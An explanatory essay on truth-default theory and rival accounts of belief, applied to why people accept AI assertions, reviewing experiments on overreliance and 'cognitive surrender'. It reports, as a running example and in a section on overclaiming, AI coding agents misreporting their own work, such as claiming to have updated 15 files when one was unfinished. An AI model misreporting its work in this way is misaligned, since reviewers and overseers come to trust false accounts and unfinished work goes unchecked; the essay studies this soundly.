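# Default acceptance of AI assertions and what prompts people to doubt them

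## What is truth-default theory, and what counts as a trigger?

The central claim of truth-default theory is that people ordinarily believe what others tell them without considering whether it is true, and start to wonder only when something makes them suspicious. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, developed the theory from experiments on lying and lie detection. He had conversations between people in mind, but the theory also bears on artificial intelligence because AI systems now write summaries, reference lists and progress reports that people rely on at work, and some of what they write is false.

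An AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself, told a Reddit user that it had updated 15 files. The user later discovered that it had missed one: it had defined a function and never called it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to such programs, paraphrases the user's post and counts 679 cases in which an agent misreported its own actions. A reviewer might read a report like this one, which is fluent, specific and correct in 14 of its 15 claims, and believe it without ever deciding to trust it, because the thought that it might be false never comes up. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), the likely result is that unfinished work passes without verification and the mistaken assumption spreads into later steps or another agent's work.

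Levine's theory grew out of a puzzle about why people tend to believe statements even when they have considered that they might be deceived. In a typical lie-detection experiment, participants judge which statements are honest and which are lies. Levine writes in *When to believe lies* that participants across hundreds of such studies averaged 54% correct, where guessing would give 50%. They also believed more often than they doubted, even though the experimenters had warned them that some statements might be deceptive. Levine had seen the same tendency in his first experiment, which he ran as a graduate student with Steve McCornack and published in 1990. Even the participants they had made highly suspicious leaned towards belief. On his website page *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he first attributed this tendency to flawed or lazy thinking. He later came to see it as useful,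 and took a colleague's suggestion to replace "bias" with "default" in the theory's name.

Levine set out truth-default theory in a 2014 journal article and then in a book, *Duped* (2019). In a California murder appeal, Targow (2020) attached the whole article to *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* and argued that jurors who had not yet heard the defence's opening statement lacked the context to doubt a prosecution witness.

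The truth default is a passive state in which a person believes a message and the question of its truth does not come to mind. Truth bias is the tendency of people who are asked to judge messages to call more of them true than the evidence warrants. Researchers measure it as the share of messages judged true. For example, a reviewer asked to check 100 AI claims shows truth bias by marking 80 as accurate when only 60 are. This measure doesn't cover a reviewer who forwards the document without judging its claims. Levine defines truth bias more loosely, to include passive belief, but his 2014 article explains why the distinction matters. Asking people whether a message is honest makes them consider that it might be a lie, so the experiments mostly measure people who have already left the default. He predicts that belief is even more common outside the laboratory. Psychologists dispute whether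 the passive state exists in the form he describes.

### From belief to suspicion, and sometimes back

In the example of the 15 files, the reviewer believes the agent's report when it arrives. Levine draws here on the psychologist Dan Gilbert, who argued that people believe incoming information unless they afterwards actively disbelieve it. The reviewer continues to believe the report unless something triggers suspicion. The trigger could be a software failure that makes no sense if all 15 files are up to date. If the failure is striking enough, the reviewer crosses a first threshold into suspicion, questioning whether the report is true without yet deciding. The reviewer then looks for evidence by searching memory or opening the files. With enough evidence against the report, the reviewer crosses a second threshold and judges it false. Evidence in its favour leads to a considered judgment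 that it is true. If the search turns up little either way, the reviewer may stay suspicious for a while but eventually goes back to believing the report.

Someone who doubts a report, checks it and finds nothing decisive ends up believing it again, without having learned anything that supports it. Levine presumes that the first threshold, for suspicion, is more sensitive than the second, so people should suspect deception more often than they conclude it occurred. He doesn't quantify either threshold.

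The sequence can also finish well after someone receives the message. A 2002 study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues, which Levine cites, found that in everyday life people mostly discover lies well after the fact, through a confession or evidence that contradicts what they were told. The Reddit user's "later" fits that pattern.

### The five triggers

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) uses "trigger" to mean anything that pushes a person over either threshold, from belief to suspicion or from suspicion to a judgment of deception. The 2014 article names five kinds of trigger and says there may be others. This makes the theory harder to refute than it looks, because a defender can account for any unexplained doubt by proposing a sixth kind.

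People know that others usually lie for a reason, so a suspected motive can set off doubt. A buyer may wonder whether a seller who swears that a car has never been in an accident is telling the truth. In experiments by Levine and two colleagues, participants believed almost all confessions to wrongdoing but doubted denials more often, presumably because so few people gain by confessing falsely. Similarly, a shopper might grow wary of a retailer's chatbot that keeps recommending the retailer's own brand. But the listener has to think of the motive. Markowitz and colleagues cite research in which recognising a speaker as a well-known politician was not enough to make people consider whether the speaker was telling the truth.

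Demeanour is the overall impression that a source's manner gives, such as confidence or friendliness, as distinct from what it says. A colleague who hesitates and looks at the floor while explaining a missing payment will strike many people as dishonest. An AI's text also has a manner, even without a face or voice, and a user might become suspicious if a brisk, confident chatbot suddenly became evasive.

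Other triggers lie in the content. One is a lack of coherence, when parts of what a source says contradict each other. A friend might say she spent the evening alone at home, then ten minutes later complain about the service at the restaurant that night. An AI-written summary might give total sales of 500 units above a table whose rows add up to 430. Anyone can spot these contradictions without knowing anything about the friend's evening or the company's sales.

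Correspondence, by contrast, is agreement between what a source says and independent evidence or knowledge. Someone who has just stepped off the 8.15 train will not believe a colleague who says it was cancelled. In July 2025, an Australian government department published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte that cited academic papers that did not exist and quoted words that a federal judge had never written. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a law professor at the same university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He told the Associated Press that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret" (Newsday, 2025), and went on to find up to 20 errors in the report. Deloitte would not say whether AI had produced the errors, but its revised version disclosed the use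 of a generative AI system, and the firm agreed to refund part of its fee.

Rudge became suspicious because he happened to know the professor's work. A reader who did not know it would have seen a plausible book title and had no trigger for doubt. Most people learned of the problem from the press, which first reported the errors in late August, according to Fortune (2025).

For them the trigger was a third party's warning, the last of Levine's five. An everyday example is a neighbour mentioning that a certain roofer takes deposits and disappears. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described a case involving AI in an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Knowing that chatbots invent references, he checked every citation, and he went through several rounds of revision. The journal's editor then queried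 one citation, which the chatbot turned out to have invented. Topaz had a general reason for suspicion and acted on it, but his check missed the false reference, and he went back to believing in it until the editor raised the question.

### Why a trigger can mislead

A trigger only has to make people doubt, whether or not the doubt is deserved. *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection* (Levine, 2022) distinguishes four terms that help in judging whether it is. Cues are specific behaviours that an observer can count or time, such as averted glances, speech errors or the number of details in a story. They tend to occur in clusters, and a cluster makes up a demeanour. Content is the meaning of what someone says. Context is whatever a listener needs to know to understand that meaning and think critically about it, including the situation, the speaker's background and what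 came before.

The same feature of a message can serve as a cue or as content, depending on what the listener does with it. A listener who counts the details in an alibi is treating them as a cue, while one who asks whether each detail makes sense and fits what else is known is treating them as content. Similarly, noticing that an AI's report has 40 footnotes would treat them as a cue, and looking up what they refer to would treat them as content. Levine's example of context is a paper reporting that people detected lies with 36% accuracy. Any reader can see that this is poor, but only someone who knows the field can see that it is also suspicious, because it is three standard deviations below the average of earlier studies and few known mechanisms would push people below chance.

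Levine advises ignoring cues and demeanour and listening to content in context. Demeanour sways people strongly, but for most speakers it has little to do with honesty. Some liars are confident and friendly, while some honest people make a bad impression; Levine mentions that autistic people may be wrongly seen as deceptive. People detect lies only a few percentage points better than chance, which he attributes to a small number of very bad liars who give themselves away. Of the two kinds of consistency, he rates correspondence as generally more useful than coherence, since a perfectly coherent story can still be untrue.

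### Why believing usually pays

A listener who believes nearly everything will sometimes believe a lie. Levine argues that believing by default is still worthwhile, partly because people who had to assess every sentence before accepting it could not learn from one another or coordinate. He also argues from the base rate, the share of all messages that are false. If lies are rare, someone who presumes honesty will be right most of the time without any effort.

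Surveys of self-reported lying support Levine. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 US adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. Sixty percent said none, and 5% of respondents accounted for almost half of all lies. The familiar figure of one or two lies a day is therefore an average that describes hardly anyone, as UAB, Levine's university at the time, pointed out when he and two co-authors published a longer study. HealthDay (2021) reported that the study followed participants for 91 days and that about 6% of them averaged more than six lies a day. Liars may misreport how often they lie, but Serota and Levine (2014), who found the same lopsided pattern in the United Kingdom, respond that other researchers have found that self-reports correlate with separate measures of lying.

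None of this carries over to AI automatically. A person dealing with a stranger can reasonably expect one of the honest majority. Users of a widely used AI model can't rely on such a majority, because they all deal with the same model and face the same odds of error on a given kind of task. The base rate also has to come from evidence about the particular system, and the available figures are easy to misread. For instance, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. Because that percentage is a share of misalignment episodes rather than of all the agents' reports, the rate of false reports could be far lower.

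### Lies, errors and overreliance

Strictly speaking, Levine's theory is about honesty rather than accuracy. He defines deception as misleading someone intentionally, knowingly or purposefully, and a lie as an outright falsehood that the teller knows is false. An honest message can therefore be wrong. Markowitz and colleagues give the example of a politician who sincerely believes a false claim: a fact-checker can mark the claim false, but the politician has not lied. In conversation, people seldom separate whether a speaker is honest from whether the speaker is right, because they generally accept what someone says if they think that person is honest. But they can still double-check a forgetful friend's directions without suspecting the friend of lying.

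Doubt about an AI will often be of this second sort. When a chatbot invents a book, researchers call it a hallucination, a word that implies no intent to deceive. Calling it a lie assumes more, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test meant to separate honesty from accuracy in AI models, acknowledges that whether such models have beliefs is still debated. The test looks for answers that stay consistent across related questions and treats those as the model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) takes a similar approach. It samples a model's answer five times in its normal role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie, and counts a later answer as a lie if it contradicts the stance in those samples.

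The report on the 15 files is hard to classify as either an error or a lie. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* calls this kind of report an overclaim, meaning a statement an agent makes about its own work that its own records contradict. An overclaim looks worse than an ordinary mistake about the world because those records are already in the text the model is working from. Yet the agents in that study overclaimed even though nobody had pressed or told them to lie. A reviewer doesn't need to settle the agent's intent before opening the files. Of Levine's triggers, only a suspected motive and a dishonest-seeming manner depend on seeing the source as a possible liar. An arithmetic slip or a nonexistent book can raise doubt about any source. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) himself applies the theory to AI, starting from students who used hallucinated references.

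In research on AI, overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. The truth default could cause either, but so could other things. A reviewer may accept a false report because they never considered whether it was true, because a deadline left no time to open the files, or because the agent had been right on the last fifty occasions and checking did not seem worth the effort. Only the first reviewer is in the state Levine describes. The other two have already considered that the report might be false, so warning them of that possibility would give them no new information.

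## Do people believe by default, or are they always on guard?

Researchers can't learn whether people wonder if a message is true by asking them, because the question itself prompts them to wonder. Levine demonstrates this on his own readers in *When to believe lies*, where he remarks that, until that sentence, most of them will not have wondered whether he really wrote *Duped*. After reading it, they have at least considered the possibility that he didn't, though few will seriously doubt him. To avoid prompting the thought, some researchers use thought listing, in which participants watch something and then write down whatever went through their minds. The researchers then look for any mention of lying.

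### What people write down when nobody mentions lying

In *The Truth-Default and Video Clips*, Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore (2020) showed each participant one of six clips. These included educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an over-the-top satire of such a report. Participants listed their thoughts, and an automated search checked the lists for words related to deception. It found little scepticism except among people who had watched the satire, and not all of them were doubtful.

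A lecture gives viewers little reason to suspect anything, so it is not very surprising that they didn't mention lying. *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?* describes a harder test, in which 294 US voters watched a news interview with a presidential candidate who was either honest or deceptive. The researchers also varied the candidate's party. Most voters did not mention deception in their lists, and this largely held even when the candidate was deceptive and from the opposing party. When they filled in rating scales, however, voters reported distrust and suspicion, and said they had perceived deception.

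On Levine's account, the scales triggered doubt. But some voters may already have assumed that politicians bend the truth, and may not have thought this worth writing down until asked. A thought list records only what people choose to report, and a word search will miss sarcastic replies such as "sure, pal". These studies are therefore good evidence that people seldom bring up honesty unprompted, but weaker evidence that they have noticed nothing wrong.

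Clare and Levine (2019) likewise report in *Documenting the Truth-Default* that participants in lie-detection research seldom assess honesty unless prompted. But people do judge honesty in everyday life, as Clare (2014) observed in his dissertation, *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*. He set out to test whether having a personal stake in the outcome is one cause. If it is, an engineer who would have to repair any resulting damage might question an AI agent's report that a manager would simply forward.

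One of Levine's examples does not depend on what people write down. In many psychology experiments, one of the apparent participants is really a research assistant playing a part. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, writes that real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is close to zero instead of the usual 54%. He bases this on researchers' experience and gives no count. Still, researchers would soon notice if participants often identified the assistants.

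A study that asks people to rate the accuracy of an AI's answers prompts them to consider whether the answers are wrong, just as a lie-detection experiment prompts people to consider whether someone is lying. Its results may therefore reveal little about users of the same system who would never have wondered whether its answers were accurate.

### Gilbert's model: to understand is to believe

Levine's claim is about what comes to mind. Dan Gilbert, whose work Levine draws on, made a stronger claim about comprehension. In Gilbert's model, a person can't understand a statement without believing it, at least for a moment. Rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort. Gilbert called this the Spinozan model, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. He contrasted it with a view he traced to René Descartes, that people understand an idea before they accept or reject it.

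Gilbert tested the two views with Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone in 1990. They told participants they would be learning Hopi words, then showed them statements such as "a monishna is a star" on a screen, each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after that word, and participants had to press a button. If people start out neutral, as Descartes thought, the interruption should interfere equally with learning that a statement is true and learning that it is false. Instead, it made participants more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. Gilbert argued that the tone had stopped them after they had believed the statement and before they could reject it.

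This experiment's weak point is its material. People who learn that a monishna is not a star still know next to nothing about monishnas, so they have little to remember. Street (2015), in *ALIED*, cites Nadarevic and Erdfelder's argument that support for Gilbert's model comes only from cases like this, where people lack background knowledge and the statements are uninformative. Street also cites experiments in which people disbelieved as quickly and easily as they believed. Those results are hard to reconcile with a model in which disbelief always needs an extra step.

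Another difficulty is that many experiments make people choose between "lie" and "truth". Street and Daniel Richardson found that raters leaned towards "truth" when given only those two options, but leaned less when they could say they were unsure. Some of what looks like belief may be guessing. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, therefore argue for a version of Descartes's view, in which people use whatever information they have to decide what to believe.

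However, one set of results is hard for both Gilbert and his critics to explain. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) gave participants coherent narratives that mixed true statements with explicitly false ones, and distracted half the participants while they took the statements in. Whether or not they had been distracted, participants misremembered false statements as true, and the false statements influenced their judgments. Distraction can't easily explain an error that undistracted participants also made. Participants also weren't guessing about unmarked statements, because the experimenters had told them which ones were false. Memory tests are limited here, though, because a participant could have disbelieved a statement on first hearing it and later remembered the statement but forgotten that it was labelled false.

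Levine's theory could be right even if Gilbert's is wrong, because people may rarely understand a statement without believing it, even if they can.

### Street's account: an informed guess

Chris Street, a cognitive psychologist at Keele University, argues that people have no built-in leaning towards belief. He told the Association for Psychological Science's *Careers Up Close* that "there is no truth bias—at least not in the traditional sense". In his view, people make sensible judgments from the information they have, and they more often judge statements to be true because most people are honest most of the time.

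He calls this the adaptive lie detector account, or ALIED. It distinguishes two sorts of information. Individuating information bears on the particular statement, such as CCTV footage that confirms someone's story. Context-general information applies across many statements, such as "salespeople often lie to me" or "Wayne rarely lies". People prefer to use individuating information when it is reliable. As it gets weaker, they rely more on context-general information, including their sense of how common lying is.

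Street describes the account as Bayesian in principle, meaning that people start with a prior expectation and adjust it according to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a reviewer knows that 10% of an AI agent's reports are false, so the odds are 9 to 1 that the next one is true. That report is oddly vague, which the reviewer has found to be twice as common in false reports as in true ones. The odds fall to 9 to 2, which still leaves an 82% chance that the report is true, so the reviewer sensibly believes it. Suppose instead that a software test fails, which is 50 times as likely when the report is false. The odds become 9 to 50, or about a 15% chance that the report is true. The reviewer reasons the same way in both cases, but an onlooker who saw only the vague reports might conclude that the reviewer believed everything by default.

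If Street is right, the truth bias should reverse when people expect lies. He points to police officers, who tend to expect suspects to lie and are biased towards judging statements false. But Levine writes on his website that he has never seen a lie bias in his own data. Street acknowledges that making people suspicious sometimes only weakens the truth bias, and suggests that they may be combining their suspicion with a more general belief that people are honest.

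Street and David Peebles have also built a computer model of the process. It first learns from examples of liars and truth-tellers how often a behaviour, such as scratching the nose, accompanies each. When a new speaker shows that behaviour, the model retrieves the more active of two memories, one linking the behaviour to honesty and the other to deception. A memory's activation depends on how often and how recently that pairing has occurred, plus some random noise. A memory that conflicts with the present context loses some activation, so context decides the judgement when the two memories are about equally active but rarely overrides a strong cue. Street told APS that the model closely fitted existing data, and that its new predictions held up when his team tested them on fresh data.

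Other evidence fits ALIED less well. Street discusses a 2013 study by Bond and colleagues in which judges knew whether each speaker had an incentive to lie, and the incentive perfectly indicated who was lying. Judges who relied on it were almost always right. When they could also observe the speakers' behaviour, their accuracy fell to just under 80%, because they gave weight to this less reliable cue. Street replies that ALIED does not cover how people combine several pieces of individuating information, and suggests that behaviour may be more noticeable. This defence narrows the theory and leaves open the possibility that a reviewer who has a decisive test result could still be swayed by an AI's confident prose.

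### Epistemic vigilance

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues proposed in 2010 that people have a set of mental processes, which they called epistemic vigilance, that monitor what others say for reasons to doubt it. These processes run alongside comprehension, mostly without conscious effort. Sperber and his colleagues compared them to the way people walk down a crowded street, trusting strangers not to barge into them but staying alert enough to step aside if someone veers towards them. Some of these processes assess the source, including whether the speaker is competent and means well, while others assess the content, above all whether it fits what the listener already believes.

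The proposal rests on an evolutionary argument. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and listening would soon do people more harm than good. Humans could only have come to depend on communication so heavily if they were also good at filtering it. Levine also starts from people's dependence on communication, but concludes that easy communication is worth being deceived occasionally.

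Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extended the case in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that people are much less gullible than is commonly thought, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail to persuade people who aren't already inclined to agree. He also expects people to become more stubborn, not more gullible, when their more sophisticated thinking is disrupted. Gilbert's model implies the opposite, since interrupted listeners should still believe what they heard.

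Some evidence favours Mercier. Street reports an experiment by Millar and Millar in which suspicious participants judged messages while doing a demanding second task. They made 7.4% more lie judgments than participants with an easier load, but the difference was not statistically significant. The heavier load evidently did not make them more likely to believe the messages. Street also cites studies in which children as young as four used reliable information about a particular claim when they had it, instead of believing or disbelieving everything.

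The largest body of evidence on Mercier's side comes from research on misinformation. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, which found that people more often reject true information than accept false information. This is evidence against the idea that internet users believe anything they read. It is much weaker evidence against the truth default, because people sorting information into true and false have already been asked to judge whether it is true. Levine could accept the result and still hold that the same people would scroll past most of those items without considering whether they were true.

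Levine's own theory also requires something like vigilance, because a contradiction can trigger suspicion only if some part of the mind registers that two statements don't fit together. Sperber and his colleagues never claimed that people consciously ask whether each sentence is true, so a listener could monitor constantly and still have nothing to write on a thought list. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much this monitoring catches. Mercier thinks it catches most of what matters, whereas Levine thinks most lies get past it.

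### How to tell the accounts apart

Levine and Street, the two main rivals, jointly compared their theories in *Lie–truth judgments* (2024). They agree that ALIED and truth-default theory make many of the same predictions about behaviour but describe very different processes. Both see people's tendency to believe as adaptive, Street because people make good use of the available information and Levine because believing others makes communication efficient. In ALIED, people judge a statement true or false by the same process, whereas in truth-default theory only a judgment of "false" requires a trigger.

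Street had earlier pointed out that the predictions differ when most messages are false. A judge who has no useful evidence and calls 70% of messages true will be right 66% of the time if 90% of the messages are true, but only 34% of the time if 90% are false. Levine and Hee Sun Park had described this pattern, in which accuracy rises with the share of honest messages. Street expects the pattern to reverse if the judge knows that most messages are false. The judge would then call 70% of them false and, if 90% are false, be right 66% of the time.

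This test is less decisive than it looks, because Levine can reply that telling people to expect lies is itself a trigger. A stronger test of both theories would compare the effort needed to judge something true with the effort needed to judge it a lie. Street complained in 2015 that he could not tell whether truth-default theory implied that judging something a lie takes more effort. Levine was more explicit in his 2021 commentary, writing that suspicion, doubt and distrust "require activation and cognitive effort".

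To build on that, researchers could teach one group that most of a source's messages are true and another that most are false, then have both groups judge messages that offer few clues, with and without a distracting second task. If disbelief is inherently harder, "false" judgments should be slower and more impaired by distraction in both groups. Street would expect people to have more trouble with whichever answer goes against what they have learned, so the group that expects falsehoods should find it easy to answer "false". The Millar and Millar result somewhat supports his view. Levine could still answer that the effort lies in becoming suspicious, and that the experimenters had already made everyone suspicious.

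The experiment would therefore need another condition in which nobody mentions truth. Participants could use an AI's report to finish some other task, with the evidence one click away, while the researchers record who opens it and how long each person spends reading each sentence. Readers who slow down at a contradiction but never open the evidence or list any doubt would be vigilant but not suspicious. If they don't slow down either, they would be closer to the passive state Levine describes.

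### What each account implies for a reviewer

The dispute matters in practice for cases like the agent that claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one. If Levine is right, the reviewer's main problem is that they never think to ask whether the agent's claims are true. A form that requires the reviewer to mark each of the 15 claims as true or false would raise that question with little effort.

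Street's account suggests that the form could fail. A reviewer who has only the agent's word will rely on its record and, if that record is good, will mark all 15 claims as true, accepting the false one even after considering it. Evidence about each file, such as a list of changes or a test result, would help. Street also recommends letting people answer "unsure" so that they don't have to present a guess as a judgment. He adds that removing bias in this way won't necessarily make people more accurate, but "unsure" answers would at least show which files still need checking.

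On the vigilance account, the reviewer has been monitoring the report all along and has found it competent, consistent and in line with expectations. Those are reasonable grounds for trusting a colleague, who would have had to work on the files to describe them so well, but an AI agent can write an equally assured sentence about a file it never finished. The remedy is to give the reviewer more informative signals. For instance, the software could display "tested" beside a claim only when a test has run, so that the unfinished file would look different from the other 14.

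## Do people accept AI assertions in the same way?

In his 2026 essay *Automated Trust*, Levine says he thinks people accept AI assertions in the same way as human ones. He argues that most of the information people receive is accurate enough to rely on, and that fact-checking is the best way to find out when it isn't. But nobody thinks to check without a trigger, so on this view a chatbot's invented reference is believed for the same reason as a colleague's lie. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of seeing AI as human, similarly warns that users may no longer think of an AI's answers as claims that could be wrong.

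These are predictions about people's mental processes. Two large sets of experiments from 2026 measured whether people go along with an AI that is wrong, which is easier to observe.

### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

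Most of the 1,372 participants could use or ignore ChatGPT in a window beside the puzzles. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. In the first study, participants without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and only 31.5% right when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

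Press reports say that people followed the wrong answers either 73% or 80% of the time. Both figures come from the paper, which reports 79.8% for its first study and 73.2% for all three studies pooled. They count only the puzzles on which a participant opened the chat and received a wrong answer. In the first study, participants opened the chat on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all of those puzzles.

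Even that overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer by themselves. Someone who has already settled on 10 cents has no reason to doubt a chatbot's answer that matches their own. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Having the chatbot also made participants more confident (77% against 65%), and those who faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the others.

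Lack of time can't be the main reason people followed the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second study, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% when participants worked alone, but it barely changed how often they followed the chatbot's wrong answers, which was 74.6% without the limit and 72.3% with it. The limit did make them worse at finding the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's wrong one.

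Payment and feedback made more difference. In the third study, with 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback, but still accepted more than half of them. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The study can't separate the effects of money and feedback because the same people got both.

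### Fewer people say "I don't know"

While Shaw and Nave recorded whether people ended up right or wrong, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether people answer at all. They asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the team's uniform colour in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People seldom write about such details online, so the language model in the experiment, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

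In the first study, people without access to the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the study with stored wrong answers in place of live ones. The gap widened. Three further studies added a condition in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last study, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

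| Study | Payment | Declined to answer: without AI | Declined to answer: with AI | Correct: without AI | Correct: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, stored answers | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, payment reminders | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, payment reminders | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
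| 4, automatic advice | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, automatic advice | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. So the AI must have led some of them to give up correct answers they knew or could have worked out, as well as leading people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer.

Confidence, by contrast, was higher with the AI. In Study 2, the only one that measured it, average confidence among unpaid participants was 29.6 out of 100 for those without the AI and 75.9 for those with it. Among paid participants, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. The paper's summary describes confidence as nearly doubling, which is true of the paid participants but understates the change among the unpaid ones, whose confidence was about two and a half times as high with the AI.

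Participants who stood to gain or lose money did slightly better. They consulted the AI less often (on 4.53 questions out of six instead of 5.27 in Study 3) and gave more correct answers when they had access to it, but they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI.

### Human advisers

Neither set of experiments can show whether people would have accepted the same wrong answers from a person. Research on advice suggests that they might not. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review finding that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's estimate, even when averaging the two estimates would make them more accurate. But people in those studies generally had an estimate of their own, whereas many people have no view about the colour of an animated turtle.

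*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI and human advisers. Participants answered two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an adviser who argued for one of the answers. In the last of four experiments, the adviser was either another participant or GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. Participants ended up choosing the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5, compared with 65% when it was another participant. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, the figures were 83% for GPT-5 and 50% for human advisers.

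GPT-5's advantage seems to come mostly from what it writes, so it doesn't show that people defer to machines as such. The researchers had not told participants whether their adviser was human. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI, but those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance, and whether they thought the person was an AI made no significant difference to how persuaded they were. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and the researchers had instructed it to be as persuasive as possible, which ordinary users don't do. In an earlier experiment, a chatbot that could argue its case changed people's minds 42% of the time, compared with 17% for one that only stated an answer.

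Jones and colleagues found that participants trusted the chatbot from the start and withdrew that trust only when they had evidence against it. The researchers had expected participants to be wary until it proved itself. In the second experiment, where participants never learned the right answers, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them on the fifth question 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times. In the first experiment, where participants learned the right answers after each conversation, the figures were 61% and 95%.

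Truth-default theory would predict this, but the participants' behaviour is better described as truth bias, because they were not in the passive state that Levine describes. They had been told that "the advisor may not always be correct" and asked to think critically. Those who received no feedback evidently still had some doubt, since they rated the consistently wrong chatbot as mistaken more often than the consistently right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed it just as readily.

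### A default or a decision?

The percentages in these experiments don't estimate how often people accept errors in everyday use, because Shaw and Nave chose puzzles with tempting wrong answers, Marcoccia and colleagues chose trivia that their AI would get wrong, and little was at stake in either. More importantly, neither team measured whether participants ever had doubts. This gap is common. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) tabulate 18 studies of how people use conversational AI and similar tools. All 18 examine whether people relied on the output, but only two examine scepticism, which the reviewers define as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or need checking.

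Shaw and Nave infer minimal scrutiny when a participant gave the chatbot's answer. But a participant could also have given that answer after checking it badly, or after deciding that the chatbot is usually right about sums. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI followed wrong answers more often. This may be evidence that they chose to rely on the chatbot, but they filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles and may partly have been describing what they had just done.

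The confidence ratings in Marcoccia and colleagues' second study are more informative, because each one prompted participants to consider that their answer might be wrong. Those with the AI still gave an average rating of about 75 out of 100, so many of them must have considered the possibility of error after answering and thought it unlikely. That doesn't rule out a truth default when they first read the AI's answer.

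An experiment could separate the two by changing things that matter only to someone who has thought about checking. Suppose participants plan a journey using an AI's summary of train times, with the official timetable available. The timetable opens instantly for some participants and takes two minutes to load for others. Before submitting their plans, half of each group answer the question "Is this summary clear?" and the other half answer "Is this summary correct?"

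People who have considered whether to check the summary should check it more often when checking is quick, whichever question they get. Asking them whether it is correct should make little difference, because they have already thought about that. If people are instead relying on the truth default, hardly anyone asked whether the summary is clear will open the timetable, even when it opens instantly, but many more will if asked whether it is correct. Some might take the question about correctness as a hint that there is a mistake, so the researchers would need to present it as a routine part of the form. Repeating the experiment with a summary from a human assistant would then show whether people treat the two sources alike.

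### When people distrust AI

Some research suggests that people are biased against AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises several studies of how people react when they learn that AI produced something. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI reduced trust because it made the work seem less legitimate. In another study, people rated news articles more favourably when the label named a human author, even where the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility without labels.

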